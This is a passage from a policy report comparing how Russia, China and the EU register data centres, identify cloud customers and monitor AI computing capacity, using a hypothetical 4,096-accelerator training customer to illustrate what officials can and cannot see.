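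The first entries, in April 2026, came from large operators with state connections. RTK-TsOD, part of Rostelecom, registered a Moscow site designed for 4,000 racks and is working to add the rest of its 26 data centres. The state nuclear corporation Rosatom registered two sites, including Xelent in north-west Russia, which has 954 rack spaces and a 10 MW power connection, according to CNews' *Дата-центры «Росатома» «Москва-2» и Xelent включены в реестр ЦОД Минцифры* (2026). Rosatom's data-centre company wants the register to include a category for sites being planned or built. The ministry would then learn of large projects earlier, if their owners chose to register them.

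Xelent gives a sense of scale. The hypothetical customer's servers would take up more than half of the site's connection even before cooling.

A newer measure could give the ministry a fuller picture of capacity. Under a presidential decree, commercial data centres are to reserve 10% of their capacity for services on the "white list", the sites that stay available when the authorities cut off mobile internet. CNews' *Дата-центры могут передать под временное управление за отказ резервировать мощности* (2026) reports that the calculation includes powered rack space and the operator's own computing resources, including those it rents out as cloud services. To prove that it has reserved 10%, an operator would presumably have to disclose its total capacity. Data centres that serve only their owners are exempt, so a company training models in its own building would not have to disclose its capacity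 under the decree.

The ministry said on 10 November 2026 that it was still working out how to apply the decree. CNews, citing sources who spoke to Vedomosti, reported that operators who refused could face temporary state administration. Operators without spare capacity would have to disconnect existing customers, starting with those they had ranked as lower priority. Operators could still rent out the reserved space, but would have to warn customers that they might need to leave within a day.

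## China: licences, real names and security reviews for cloud services

In China, a company needs a state licence to sell computing power and must refuse customers who have not given their real identity. The licence requirement is stricter than Russia's register because the ministry can refuse an application. Cloud providers that want government customers must also undergo a security assessment, and companies that offer AI services to the public must file information about them with the internet regulator. Only the filing duty is specific to AI, and it applies to the company running the AI service, which may not own the chips.

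### Getting a licence

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecom companies by type of service. Its catalogue puts colocation, server rental and cloud computing under one type, "internet data centre" services. Cloud computing is listed there as "internet resource collaboration", a name the ministry introduced in the 2015 edition. A firm that rents out cabinets therefore needs the same licence as one that rents out accelerators by the hour. Russia's hosting law, by contrast, probably doesn't cover colocation. A company that trains models on its own machines in its own building doesn't need the Chinese licence, because it isn't selling any of these services.

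An applicant for a licence needs registered capital of at least 1 million yuan (about $150,000) to operate in a single province, or 10 million yuan to operate in several. It must also show that it has suitable staff, premises and security arrangements. The licence runs for five years, and each year the holder reports to the regulator on its business, its network and its compliance with security rules. A company that sells without a licence forfeits what it earned and pays a fine of three to five times that amount. If it earned less than 50,000 yuan, the fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan.

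The annual reports cover the seller, but the regulator can also receive some data about customers, because licensed data centres must run an information-security system that connects to the regulator's platform. Under the industry's technical standard for this system, operators send basic data on their machine rooms, their customers and the IP addresses they have assigned. In India, providers hand over the equivalent data only when an official asks. MIIT wanted the Chinese system for tracing and blocking illegal websites, and a list of IP addresses would not show how many accelerators a customer has or what it is computing.

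MIIT has also tried to shorten the resale chains that hide the end user. From January 2017 to March 2018, it pursued unlicensed sellers and told licensed companies to stop supplying bandwidth and IP addresses to unlicensed resellers. Where companies obey, MIIT can at least identify and punish every seller in a chain.

### Foreign clouds and their Chinese partners

Foreign companies have mostly been unable to get this licence. China lets foreign investors own up to 50% of many kinds of telecom business, but it made no commitment to open data-centre services when it joined the World Trade Organization. For years, only investors from Hong Kong and Macau were exempt, and they could own up to 50%.

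Amazon and Microsoft therefore supply the technology, while Chinese companies hold the licences and run the services. Sinnet operates the Amazon Web Services region in Beijing, NWCD operates the one in Ningxia, and 21Vianet operates Microsoft Azure in China. In 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy Amazon's physical equipment in Beijing for up to 2 billion yuan. Amazon explained at the time that Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain technology used in cloud services.

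Customers of these services contract with the Chinese operator, which keeps their identity records and deals with Chinese officials. An Amazon cloud account opened outside China does not work in the Chinese regions, and opening an account there normally requires a Chinese business licence. The hypothetical foreign company that wants 4,096 accelerators for 90 days would first have to set up a Chinese subsidiary or find a Chinese provider that accepts foreign documents.

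In April 2024 MIIT announced a pilot that removes the limit on foreign ownership of data-centre services and several other telecom businesses in parts of Beijing and Shanghai, in Hainan and in Shenzhen. The company and its facilities must both be in the pilot area. In early 2025 MIIT approved the first 13 foreign-invested companies, counting all the services in the pilot. A foreign cloud provider with its own licence would have the same customer-identification duties as a Chinese one, so the pilot could change which company keeps the customer records but would not change what they contain.

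### Two real-name laws

Under real-name registration, China's form of customer identification, a provider may supply the service only to users who have given their true identity. The general rule is in the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, originally as Article 24. The legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, and NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* gives 1 January 2026 as the date the amended text took effect. The rule is now Article 26.

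The article applies to companies that provide network access, domain names, telephone lines, information publishing or instant messaging, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. It does not mention hosting or cloud services. A cloud provider that connects a customer's website to the internet fits the words "network access" well enough, but one that rents out a training cluster with no public website fits less well.

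The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of 2022 removed most of this doubt. Article 21 lists the services for which a provider must require true identity information when it signs a contract or confirms the service, and explicitly includes server hosting, space rental and cloud services. The provider must refuse service to customers who do not supply the information. The law took effect on 1 December 2022. Its stated aim is to prevent and punish fraud committed remotely by phone or internet, and the drafters presumably included servers because fraudsters need somewhere to run fake shops and banking pages.

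The law does not specify which documents prove an identity, so practice varies by provider. On its Chinese site, Alibaba Cloud has let individuals verify themselves through the payment service Alipay, or by entering a name and identity-card number and completing a face scan. A company gives its registered name and its number in the national business register, then shows that the person opening the account is acting for it. To do this, either its legal representative completes a face scan, or the customer confirms the amount of a small payment that Alibaba Cloud sends to the company's bank account.

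This ties the account to the company more firmly than E2E Networks' check does in India, but it does not show who controls the company, because a legal representative may be a nominee with little say in the business.

### What banks must do and clouds need not

The fraud law regulates both banks and cloud providers, and its drafters went further in the rules for banks, where they were worried about money.

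Banks must carry out due diligence on their customers and identify the beneficial owners, while cloud providers must only obtain true identity information. The central bank organises a system that counts how many bank accounts a customer holds across institutions, and a similar system counts phone cards. The law creates no such system for cloud accounts, so if a developer split its work among four providers, nobody would have to add up its accounts. Banks must also look for suspicious transactions. The nearest equivalent for cloud providers is a duty of reasonable care to detect customers who use hosting or storage to support fraud.

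The same gap exists for resale. A company that buys SIM cards for connected devices and resells the devices must record each buyer's identity and pass it to the telecom operator. A company that resells cloud capacity must identify its customers if it is itself providing a cloud service, but it does not have to tell the provider it buys from who they are.

The law makes it harder to borrow somebody else's identity. Article 31 bans selling, renting out or lending internet accounts, and helping others pass a real-name check. Offenders lose their gains and pay a fine of one to ten times those gains, or up to 200,000 yuan if the gains were small. In serious cases the police can detain them for up to 15 days. A Chinese company that took a developer's money to open an account in its own name for the developer would risk these penalties.

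### How the state gets the information

Providers keep most of the information they collect under the two laws until an official has a reason to request it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to give the police and state security agencies technical support in investigating crimes and protecting national security. The fraud law also requires providers to help promptly when the police collect evidence in a fraud case. If a provider finds signs of fraud through its own monitoring, it must report them to the authorities without waiting for a request.

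However, the Cybersecurity Law also requires operators to keep user information confidential. Article 32, in CSET's translation, limits officials to using what they obtain in cybersecurity work "solely for the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity". On paper, an official could not use customer data gathered for that purpose to study the AI industry. It is hard to judge how much this restrains anyone in practice, because the state security agencies are separately entitled to assistance and "national security" could cover a great deal.

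For the hypothetical customer, the provider would hold a verified company name, the identity of whoever passed the check, some months of logs and its own invoices for 8.8 million chip-hours. Neither law requires the provider to report that number, ask what the chips are for or treat a customer of this size differently from a shop renting one server.

### Penalties and enforcement

Under the Cybersecurity Law, a provider that serves an unidentified customer first receives an order to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The fraud law raised the maximum fine to 5 million yuan, about $735,000, and allows fines of up to 200,000 yuan on the managers responsible.

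Even the higher figure is small for a large cloud provider. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the hypothetical customer would pay about $17.7 million for its 90 days, roughly 24 times the maximum fine. Both laws also let regulators suspend the business or revoke its licence, which is the more serious threat. A provider cannot lawfully sell computing power in China without a licence, so a big company has reason to follow the identity rules even though the fines would not worry it.

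In 2017 the communications regulator in Guangdong province applied the real-name rule, then Article 24, to Alibaba Cloud, a major cloud provider. It found that the company had not properly checked customers' identities, which had allowed one customer to register a website in another organisation's name. The regulator ordered the company to fix the problem, a mild first response. Officials were therefore reading the article as covering a cloud provider five years before the fraud law mentioned cloud services.

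Evidence since then is thinner. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. But the campaign also covered online content and data protection, and the totals do not separate out cloud providers or identity checks, so we can't tell from them whether a provider that skips the checks on a large customer is likely to face enforcement.

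### The draft cybercrime law

On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law that would add to the real-name rules and target more than fraud. In its explanation, the ministry describes a supply chain for online crime, in which separate groups provide accounts, technical help, advertising and payment services. It argues that punishing individual crimes afterwards cannot contain this supply chain, and it wants providers to be the "first line of defence".

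Article 11 requires anyone getting a phone card, a card for a connected device, a bank account or a payment account to give their true identity. It also bans forged documents and most trade in such cards and accounts. It affects cloud customers only indirectly, by making it harder to get the phone number or payment account needed to open a cloud account under a false identity.

Article 13 comes closer. A person or organisation that obtains network access, server hosting, space rental or certain other services, or opens a network line, must register a true identity, the installation address, the "scope of use" and similar information. "Scope of use" might come to mean something like the purpose that Indian providers must record. It might equally mean where and by whom a line may be used, since the only specific offences in the article are renting lines to others against the rules and moving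 lines without updating the registration.

Article 13 omits cloud services, although another article of the draft names them alongside hosting and space rental. The omission may be an oversight, or the drafters may have thought "space rental" covered them. It would make little difference to identity checks, because Article 21 of the fraud law would still cover cloud services. It could matter for "scope of use", which the fraud law does not mention.

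What changes most is who can be punished for a false registration.

| | Cybersecurity Law, Article 26 | Fraud law, Article 21 | Draft law, Article 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services named | Neither hosting nor cloud | Hosting and cloud | Hosting only |
| Who has the duty | The provider | The provider | The customer |
| Fine | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if the provider refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million if serious | One to ten times illegal gains, or up to 200,000 yuan if they are under 20,000 |
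| Other penalties | Suspension or loss of licence | Suspension or loss of licence | Up to 15 days' detention if serious, and blacklisting |

Article 16 would also require providers to re-check the identities behind phone cards, bank accounts and "network accounts" while the service is running. They would have to check more often in places and periods with a lot of online crime, and promptly when an account behaves abnormally. If a user failed the check, the provider would restrict, suspend or terminate the service. If "network accounts" include cloud accounts, a company could lose access to its cluster in the middle of a training run because its legal representative had changed. However, the draft would require providers to investigate objections quickly and restore the service if the customer passes.

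Article 18 would have providers limit the number of network accounts one person or organisation can open. This could catch a developer that spread a run over many accounts at one provider, but the article includes no way to count accounts across several providers.

Unlike the two laws in force, the draft also names the business of gathering and leasing computing power. Article 19 would forbid anyone to supply this service, or cloud services, to people they know are using networks to commit crimes. Article 39 would require providers of hosting, space rental or cloud services to monitor their customers, detecting and blocking illegal content, attacks, malicious code, botnets and illegally established VPNs. Because these checks cover only what a customer does to or through the internet, a provider could carry out all of them and still not know that a customer was training a model.

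Article 51 of the draft would give police more direct access by requiring network operators to provide technical interfaces and decryption for national-security work and criminal investigations, with details left to later rules. The Cybersecurity Law refers only to "technical support and assistance". The draft does not specify whether an interface would work like Russia's SORM or be a secure channel for individual requests.

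### Criticism of the draft

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that real-name rules let the authorities trace online comments and phone use to individuals, which limits anonymous speech and discourages criticism of the government. It accepts that the draft also addresses real crimes, such as fraud and child pornography, and that much of its content is already in other laws. It objects to combining these rules into one system that tracks a person across telecom, internet and banking services, and to offences as vague as "disrupting online order". It also says that police could cut off accounts and communications without meaningful oversight or redress. The right to object under Article 16 only partly addresses this concern, because the complaint goes to the provider that cut off the service.

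Nie (2026) argues in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* that the draft cybercrime law extends real-name registration to network infrastructure and would effectively end technical anonymity. This seems right about where Chinese law is heading, but it overstates what is new for rented servers, since providers have had to identify hosting and cloud customers since December 2022. The draft's additions for these servers are the customer's own liability and the extra facts to register.

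These two criticisms matter little for a company renting thousands of accelerators, which has no need to be anonymous to its supplier. They matter more for an individual who rents one small server to run a forum or a VPN, and the rules make no distinction by size. Security researchers also object to Article 25, which would forbid them to probe a network for weaknesses without permission from its operator or the authorities, and would require those with permission to tell the police five working days in advance.

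### Where the draft stands

The draft was still not law in early December 2026. Public comment closed on 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. The next formal step is for the State Council, China's cabinet, to submit a bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most legislation.

NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the bill as a backup item in the legislature's plan for every year from 2021 to 2025. The Standing Committee's plan for 2026, as revised in April, does not include it among the 15 bills for further debate, the 19 for a first reading, or the projects in preparation, though the last group does include a telecom law.

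The cabinet's own plan followed in May. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) says that the cabinet is preparing to submit the cybercrime draft, but the draft is not among the 14 bills due for submission in the plan covered by National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The two accounts can both be accurate if the cabinet is still working on the text and has set no date. Jiemian News reported that a national plan for digital development again called for progress on cybercrime legislation in October, so the project has not been abandoned. Passage before 2027 looks very unlikely.

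### Security checks for sensitive customers

A cloud provider that wants to serve government bodies or critical infrastructure goes through a separate assessment, which four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration set up in 2019. The provider applies for assessment of a specific cloud platform and submits a security plan for it, a report on business continuity and the supply chain, and an analysis of how easily customers could move their data elsewhere. Assessors also look at the backgrounds of staff who can access customer data. A pass is valid for three years, and the regulator publishes the names of platforms that hold one.

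Through the assessment, the state learns who built the platform, where its components come from and who can log in, but not what the other customers are doing. A provider that doesn't want government work can skip the assessment and still rent accelerators to private developers.

The cybersecurity review applies to the buyer. Under Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law, critical infrastructure operators that buy network products or services must undergo a national security review if the purchase may affect national security. The detailed rules, revised in 2022, cover cloud services and high-performance computers. An operator that uses a product or service without the required review, or after it fails one, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. On a 10 million yuan cloud contract, the fine would be 10 to 100 million yuan, by far the heaviest financial penalty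 in the system.

In the best-known review, the Cyberspace Administration announced in May 2023 that products from the American memory chip maker Micron had failed, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. A supplier can lose a large group of customers this way even though the legal duty is on the buyers.

The review could apply to AI computing if officials had designated a large cloud provider as critical infrastructure. "Public telecommunications and information services" are among the sectors in Article 33, but the state does not publish a full list of the operators. A designated provider might have to submit a purchase of several thousand accelerators for review. The reviewers would then learn of the new capacity before it went into use, but they would have no reason to ask which customers would rent it.

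### Filing algorithms and AI services

China's filing rules for AI focus on services the public can use. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the algorithm's name and type, its field of use and a report assessing its safety. Rules of August 2023 extended the duty to generative AI services, such as chatbots, that are open to the public and could have the same kind of influence. In practice, the operator of a new model must pass a security assessment before the public can use it. Much of the assessment concerns the training data and whether the model's answers contain banned content. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the process.

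The operator of the AI service must file. A cloud provider that rents accelerators to a chatbot company does not have to file on its behalf or check that it has filed. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The hypothetical foreign company could therefore train its model in a Chinese data centre and take it home without having to file.

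Neither set of rules requires companies to report training compute, but the filing form for generative AI may. Guides written for applicants mention an entry for the computing resources used in training, which companies that trained their own model must fill in. If the guides describe the form correctly, the regulator receives some information on compute, but it comes from the developer after training has finished. There is no sign of a FLOP threshold or of any check against the cloud provider's invoices. The US proposal of 2024 would have required the provider to report instead.

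The licensing, real-name and security rules do not require providers to report training compute. The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting computing infrastructure and monitoring risks more closely, but it does not require providers to report anything. New legislation might add such a requirement. The cabinet's 2026 agenda includes comprehensive AI legislation and better rules on computing power, according to MLex, whose summary does not mention reports on customers or training runs. For now, officials track the country's computing capacity and how heavily it is used through separate state platforms that monitor and allocate computing power.

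## China: the national computing power network

China is connecting its data centres into a network, so that a company in Shanghai can rent computing power in Inner Mongolia without finding a supplier there. The planners want to use idle machines and move computing to places with cheap electricity. To do this, they need to know which machines exist, where they are and how busy they are. They can't get this information from China's licensing and real-name rules.

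Official capacity figures are in EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second). The sample customer's 4,096 accelerators have a combined peak of about 4.1 EFLOPS.

### From hubs to a network

The project began in February 2022 as "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to send data from the crowded east to the west for processing. It has eight national hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, a translation of an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie. Four hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu–Chongqing, and the other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

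The west's main attraction is cheap power. Data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. On the sample customer's 11 gigawatt-hours, the difference comes to about 5 million yuan ($735,000). That is 4% of a $17.7 million rental bill, a premium some developers would willingly pay to keep their machines nearby.

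In December 2023, five agencies led by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, issued a policy for joining the hubs into one "national integrated computing power network". The policy set a target of having at least 60% of new capacity in the hubs by the end of 2025. CGTN (2026) reported that the hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity by March 2026.

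MIIT followed in May 2025 with its *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* (2025). The plan calls for common identifiers, interfaces and trading rules, and for connecting the leading companies' "public computing power" by 2026 and nearly all of the country's by 2028. It doesn't define "public", but the word probably means capacity offered to outside customers, in which case the plan wouldn't cover a company's private training cluster.

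In April 2026 the Politburo made the network one of six national infrastructure priorities, alongside water and electricity. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of direct investment by 2030, mostly from companies, according to China News Service (2026). The latest plan, from 26 November, would among other things "establish a unified national platform" to monitor and schedule computing, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026). China already has several platforms that each do part of this.

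### How a cluster joins

MIIT's system has a national node, regional nodes for provinces and industry nodes for particular sectors. The ministry's construction plan for the nodes sets out how a provider joins:

1. The provider registers with the regional or industry node, which verifies it.
2. The node gives its computing resources a unique identifier.
3. The provider files the identifier with the national node, and the resources enter a regional catalogue.
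4. The node connects to the provider's systems through a standard interface.

Under the 2025 action plan, the identifier encodes the resource's owner, sector, location, type and specification. A "resource" can be an AI cluster, a virtual machine or a software interface. By the end of September 2026, the national platform had issued 11.98 million identifiers and pooled 362 EFLOPS, according to UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). If both figures describe the same machines, the average identifier covers about 3% of the computing power of one of the sample customer's accelerators. The number of identifiers is therefore a poor measure of how many AI clusters have joined.

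A customer sends the node a request for computing power, and the node searches its catalogue for suitable machines and network routes. China Mobile runs its own scheduling platform. A product manager there told China Daily (2026) that the matching depends on urgency, budget and the chips needed. Remote surgery needs an immediate response, while a large training job can wait in a queue and run on distant machines.

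Suppliers can sell by the "card-hour", another name for the chip-hour. The action plan calls for common rules on measuring, pricing and trading computing power, but it describes the system as market-led and does not task officials with setting prices.

Once a cluster joins, a gateway collects "business information" in real time about its computing resources, platform, scheduling and applications. The node passes this information to the national node. The construction plan doesn't list the data fields, so it is unclear whether they include the customer's name or the number of chip-hours.

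Companies build a regional node's marketplace, but the provincial communications regulator is responsible for building its identifier and monitoring systems. Resellers, too, must register with the node before reselling capacity through it. MIIT could therefore trace a chain of resellers inside the system more easily than one outside it.

### Whether joining is compulsory

Selling through the network appears to be voluntary. Shanghai's 2026 call for computing partners invites suppliers to apply to its platform. Applicants must promise to connect, report the type and scale of their resources, and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year.

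Monitoring is closer to an obligation. In January 2026 MIIT told every province and an unspecified group of "key computing companies" to have automated monitoring of their computing resources by the end of the year. CCTV News' summary of the notice (2026) mentions no penalty for refusing, but a company that rents out computing power would be unwise to ignore the notice because it depends on MIIT for its licence. A company that only uses its own machines risks less by ignoring it, unless MIIT counts it as a key company.

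### What is running now

| Platform | Agency behind it | What it does | Latest official figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring and scheduling platform | NDRC and the National Data Administration | Monitors data centres and makes some of their capacity available for scheduling | 1,450 EFLOPS monitored in August 2026; 110 EFLOPS schedulable at the end of 2025 |
| China Computing Platform | MIIT | Gathers data from provincial platforms and runs a marketplace | 31 provinces connected, over 200 suppliers and 10,000 business users in September 2026 |
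| National computing internet service platform | MIIT | Issues identifiers and links the nodes | 362 EFLOPS pooled at the end of September 2026 |

The same machines can appear on more than one platform, so these figures can't be added together.

Nationally, AI computing capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). It reached 1,880 in March 2026, 2,185 in June and 2,592 in September. (An official figure of 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 evidently uses a different measure, because capacity did not grow almost eighteenfold in a year.)

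The monitoring platform's coverage has grown more slowly than total computing power. It covered 1,370 EFLOPS in March, or 73% of the total. Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reported 1,450 EFLOPS in late August, which is 66% of the June total and a smaller share of whatever the August total was. More than 20 scheduling operators had joined by then, but the platform's official name still included "test and verification".

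Officials can also schedule much less than they can monitor. The 110 EFLOPS available for scheduling at the end of 2025 was about 7% of national capacity. MIIT's pool in September was about 14%.

MIIT approved the first 17 regional nodes in August 2026, and Hubei launched its node in November. The three state telecom companies and the power grid company will jointly run Guizhou's node, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026).

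### Empty racks and scarce chips

Officials describe the monitoring more confidently than these figures justify. When national coverage of MIIT's platform was announced in September 2026, He Baohong, chief engineer of the state research academy CAICT, said that it had broken down regional barriers and that the country's total computing resources could now be determined. Xinhua's report of his remarks, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), also lists unclear totals and slow monitoring among the problems that had accompanied the industry's growth. Connecting 31 provincial platforms is progress from the ten reported a year earlier in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025), but each provincial platform can pass on only what its local data centres report.

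China had 15.56 million standard racks in June 2026, and 71.4% of rack capacity was occupied, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), which cited the Communist Party's Study Times. That leaves around 4.4 million racks empty. UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reported that CAICT found only seven provinces had filled more than 75% of their racks.

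Occupancy shows whether a rack has equipment in it, not whether the equipment is in use, so the share of idle accelerators could be higher or lower than 28.6%. There is less evidence on utilisation. Xinhua's *织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展* (2026) quotes an executive of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, which supplies the national supercomputing network's core site in Zhengzhou, as saying that better scheduling had raised utilisation across the network from under 50% to full load. This is a supplier's account of its own system, and the article gives no figures for individual sites.

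Elsewhere there is too little capacity. In the Ningxia hub, China Mobile used up its five-year construction plan in one year and now wants to build 60 more data centres, according to CCTV's *你中有我、我中有你* (2026). Shortages can coexist with idle capacity because many older data centres can't supply enough power or cooling to a rack of AI servers, and refitting them is expensive. Study Times also criticised some centres backed by local governments for buying mid-range and cheap chips that could not keep up with large AI models. A scheduling platform that finds customers for idle accelerators can't make unsuitable ones useful for training.

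The local governments that bought those chips were competing with one another for investment. Xi Jinping warned against this in October 2026, on a visit to a computing centre in Inner Mongolia. Local governments are also building their own scheduling platforms. Under its June 2026 plan, Chongqing aims to have 100 EFLOPS available for scheduling by 2027, nearly as much as the national test platform had at the end of 2025. In an earlier draft, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, the Chongqing Municipal Government expected the city's platform to connect with only five platforms from other provinces by 2027.

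The machines also do not always work together. Xinhua described "computing islands" that regions had built separately and to different standards. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025) reported a draft programme to write or revise more than 50 computing standards by 2027. Until suppliers adopt common standards, moving a job from one cluster to another may mean rewriting part of the software, particularly if the chips come from different makers.

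### Permission to build and the choice of chips

The state learns about a new data centre before it opens. Under China's general rules for investment projects, anyone planning a building that will use at least 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year needs an energy review before starting construction. The sample customer's servers would use that much in about 40 days, so any data centre able to house them would need a review. The application shows the planned location and power demand, but the tenants may not have signed up yet.

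Officials can also use power requirements to influence data centre design in the hubs. New data centres there are supposed to get 80% of their power from renewable sources, according to am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度*. The NDRC says developers must not all rush in at once and supply should match demand, which gives local officials a reason to reject a project.

Inspections continue after the building opens. In 2026 Shanghai is checking the energy use of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about 2 megawatts. The sample customer's 5 megawatts would put its building well above that.

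Separately, Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the rest case by case. The government has not published such a rule.

Bloomberg later reported a looser limit. In June 2026 its sources said the government was planning a 2 trillion yuan network of data centres, run mostly by state telecom companies, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of the AI chips and other technology. This report and the earlier one may count different things, since the 80% includes equipment other than AI chips. Interfax's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров* noted that the plan was at an early stage and could change. The Insider's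 *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров* said the 80% target would in effect shut out Nvidia and AMD.

At least one large state-backed site, in Zhengzhou, already works this way. It had 60,000 Chinese-made accelerators in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). A foreign developer whose software was written for Nvidia chips would have to adapt it before training there. To enforce a limit on foreign chips, officials would need to know which chips each state-funded centre has installed, but a privately funded centre would not have to disclose its chips.

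### What officials can see

Officials know from energy reviews, inspections and rack counts where the large data centres are and roughly how much power each can use.

China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa (2026), up from 42 at the end of 2025. India's customer files and Russia's voluntary register of data centres would not support a count like this. For clusters with an identifier, Chinese officials also know the owner, the location and the type of machine.

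The gaps in monitoring are in privately run capacity. Bloomberg's sources could not say how the state's network would work with the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, though the plan was to link them by 2028. In August at least 735 EFLOPS lay outside the NDRC's monitoring platform, enough for about 180 customers the size of the sample customer. MIIT's platform may cover some of this capacity, but the ministry hasn't said which companies report to it.

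Customers are harder for officials to identify. If the sample company rented its accelerators through a state marketplace, the marketplace would have a record of its account and request. If it contracted directly with a cloud provider, its verified identity would stay in the provider's files. The monitoring system might show that 4.1 EFLOPS at a site had come into use, and an official could then ask the provider who was using it. Officials in India have no such signal to tell them when to ask.

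Officials learn least about what the computing power is used for, and what they do learn comes mostly from applications and subsidy claims. Companies that applied to rent computing power in Shanghai's first round needed a definite use for it and a research or development plan. Hubei gives out computing vouchers, and its data bureau knows from the claims that chip design, health care and animation are among the main users. Large developers may not need either program. None of the published plans sets a FLOP threshold or calls for training runs to be reported. Load data could still hint that a job is a training run, because a chatbot's load falls when its users are asleep and a training run's load usually doesn't.

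The network could also make it harder to hide a training run by splitting it among several providers, because a marketplace that handled all the rentals would have them under one account. Splitting may be getting more practical. Liu reports Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at a single site. The network's planners want companies to be able to train this way. But if a developer arranged it privately with four providers, the platforms might record only four busy clusters, with no sign that they were part of the same run.

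## European Union: cloud providers under NIS2 and the AI Act

The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022, a cybersecurity law, requires compute providers to register with a national authority and report serious cyber incidents. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of very large AI models to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The US proposal of 2024 would have made cloud providers identify their customers and report large training runs. The EU instead makes developers responsible for reporting, and no EU-wide law requires cloud providers to verify who their customers are.

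### Which companies NIS2 covers

NIS2 (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law before it binds any company. It applies to companies in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and lists both cloud providers and data-centre operators. Colocation counts as a data-centre service.

NIS2 mostly exempts small firms. It applies to companies of medium size and above, which broadly means those with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and balance sheet total. Cloud and data-centre companies with at least 250 staff, or with more than €50 million in turnover and €43 million in assets, are "essential entities". The rest are "important entities", which the authorities supervise only when there is some sign that they have broken the rules. A provider that owned the sample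 customer's 4,096 accelerators would almost certainly be covered, because the $17.7 million rental alone would take its turnover past €10 million and the chips would take its balance sheet well past the same amount.

NIS2 does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data-centre service if the company runs it for its own purposes, such as training models.

A cloud provider falls under the jurisdiction of one member state, normally the one where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, even if it has machines in several. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states it serves. If it doesn't, any of those states can take legal action against it.

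### What goes on the register

Under Article 27, a cloud provider or data-centre operator must give its national authority:

- its name and type of business
- the addresses of its main office and other legal establishments in the EU, or of its representative
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the member states where it provides services
- its IP address ranges

The authority passes everything except the IP ranges to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which keeps an EU-wide register. Other national authorities can consult the register on request. Companies have three months to report a change in their details.

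The NIS2 register lists providers rather than individual facilities. Entries record legal establishments, meaning offices or subsidiaries, so they need not include data centre locations, and they have no field for IT load or accelerators. Registration is a notification, so a company does not need approval before it starts selling, whereas in China it does.

### Security measures and user accounts

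Article 21 of NIS2 requires companies to manage their security risks and lists ten areas they must cover, including backups, encryption, staff security and the security of suppliers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the details for cloud and data-centre companies.

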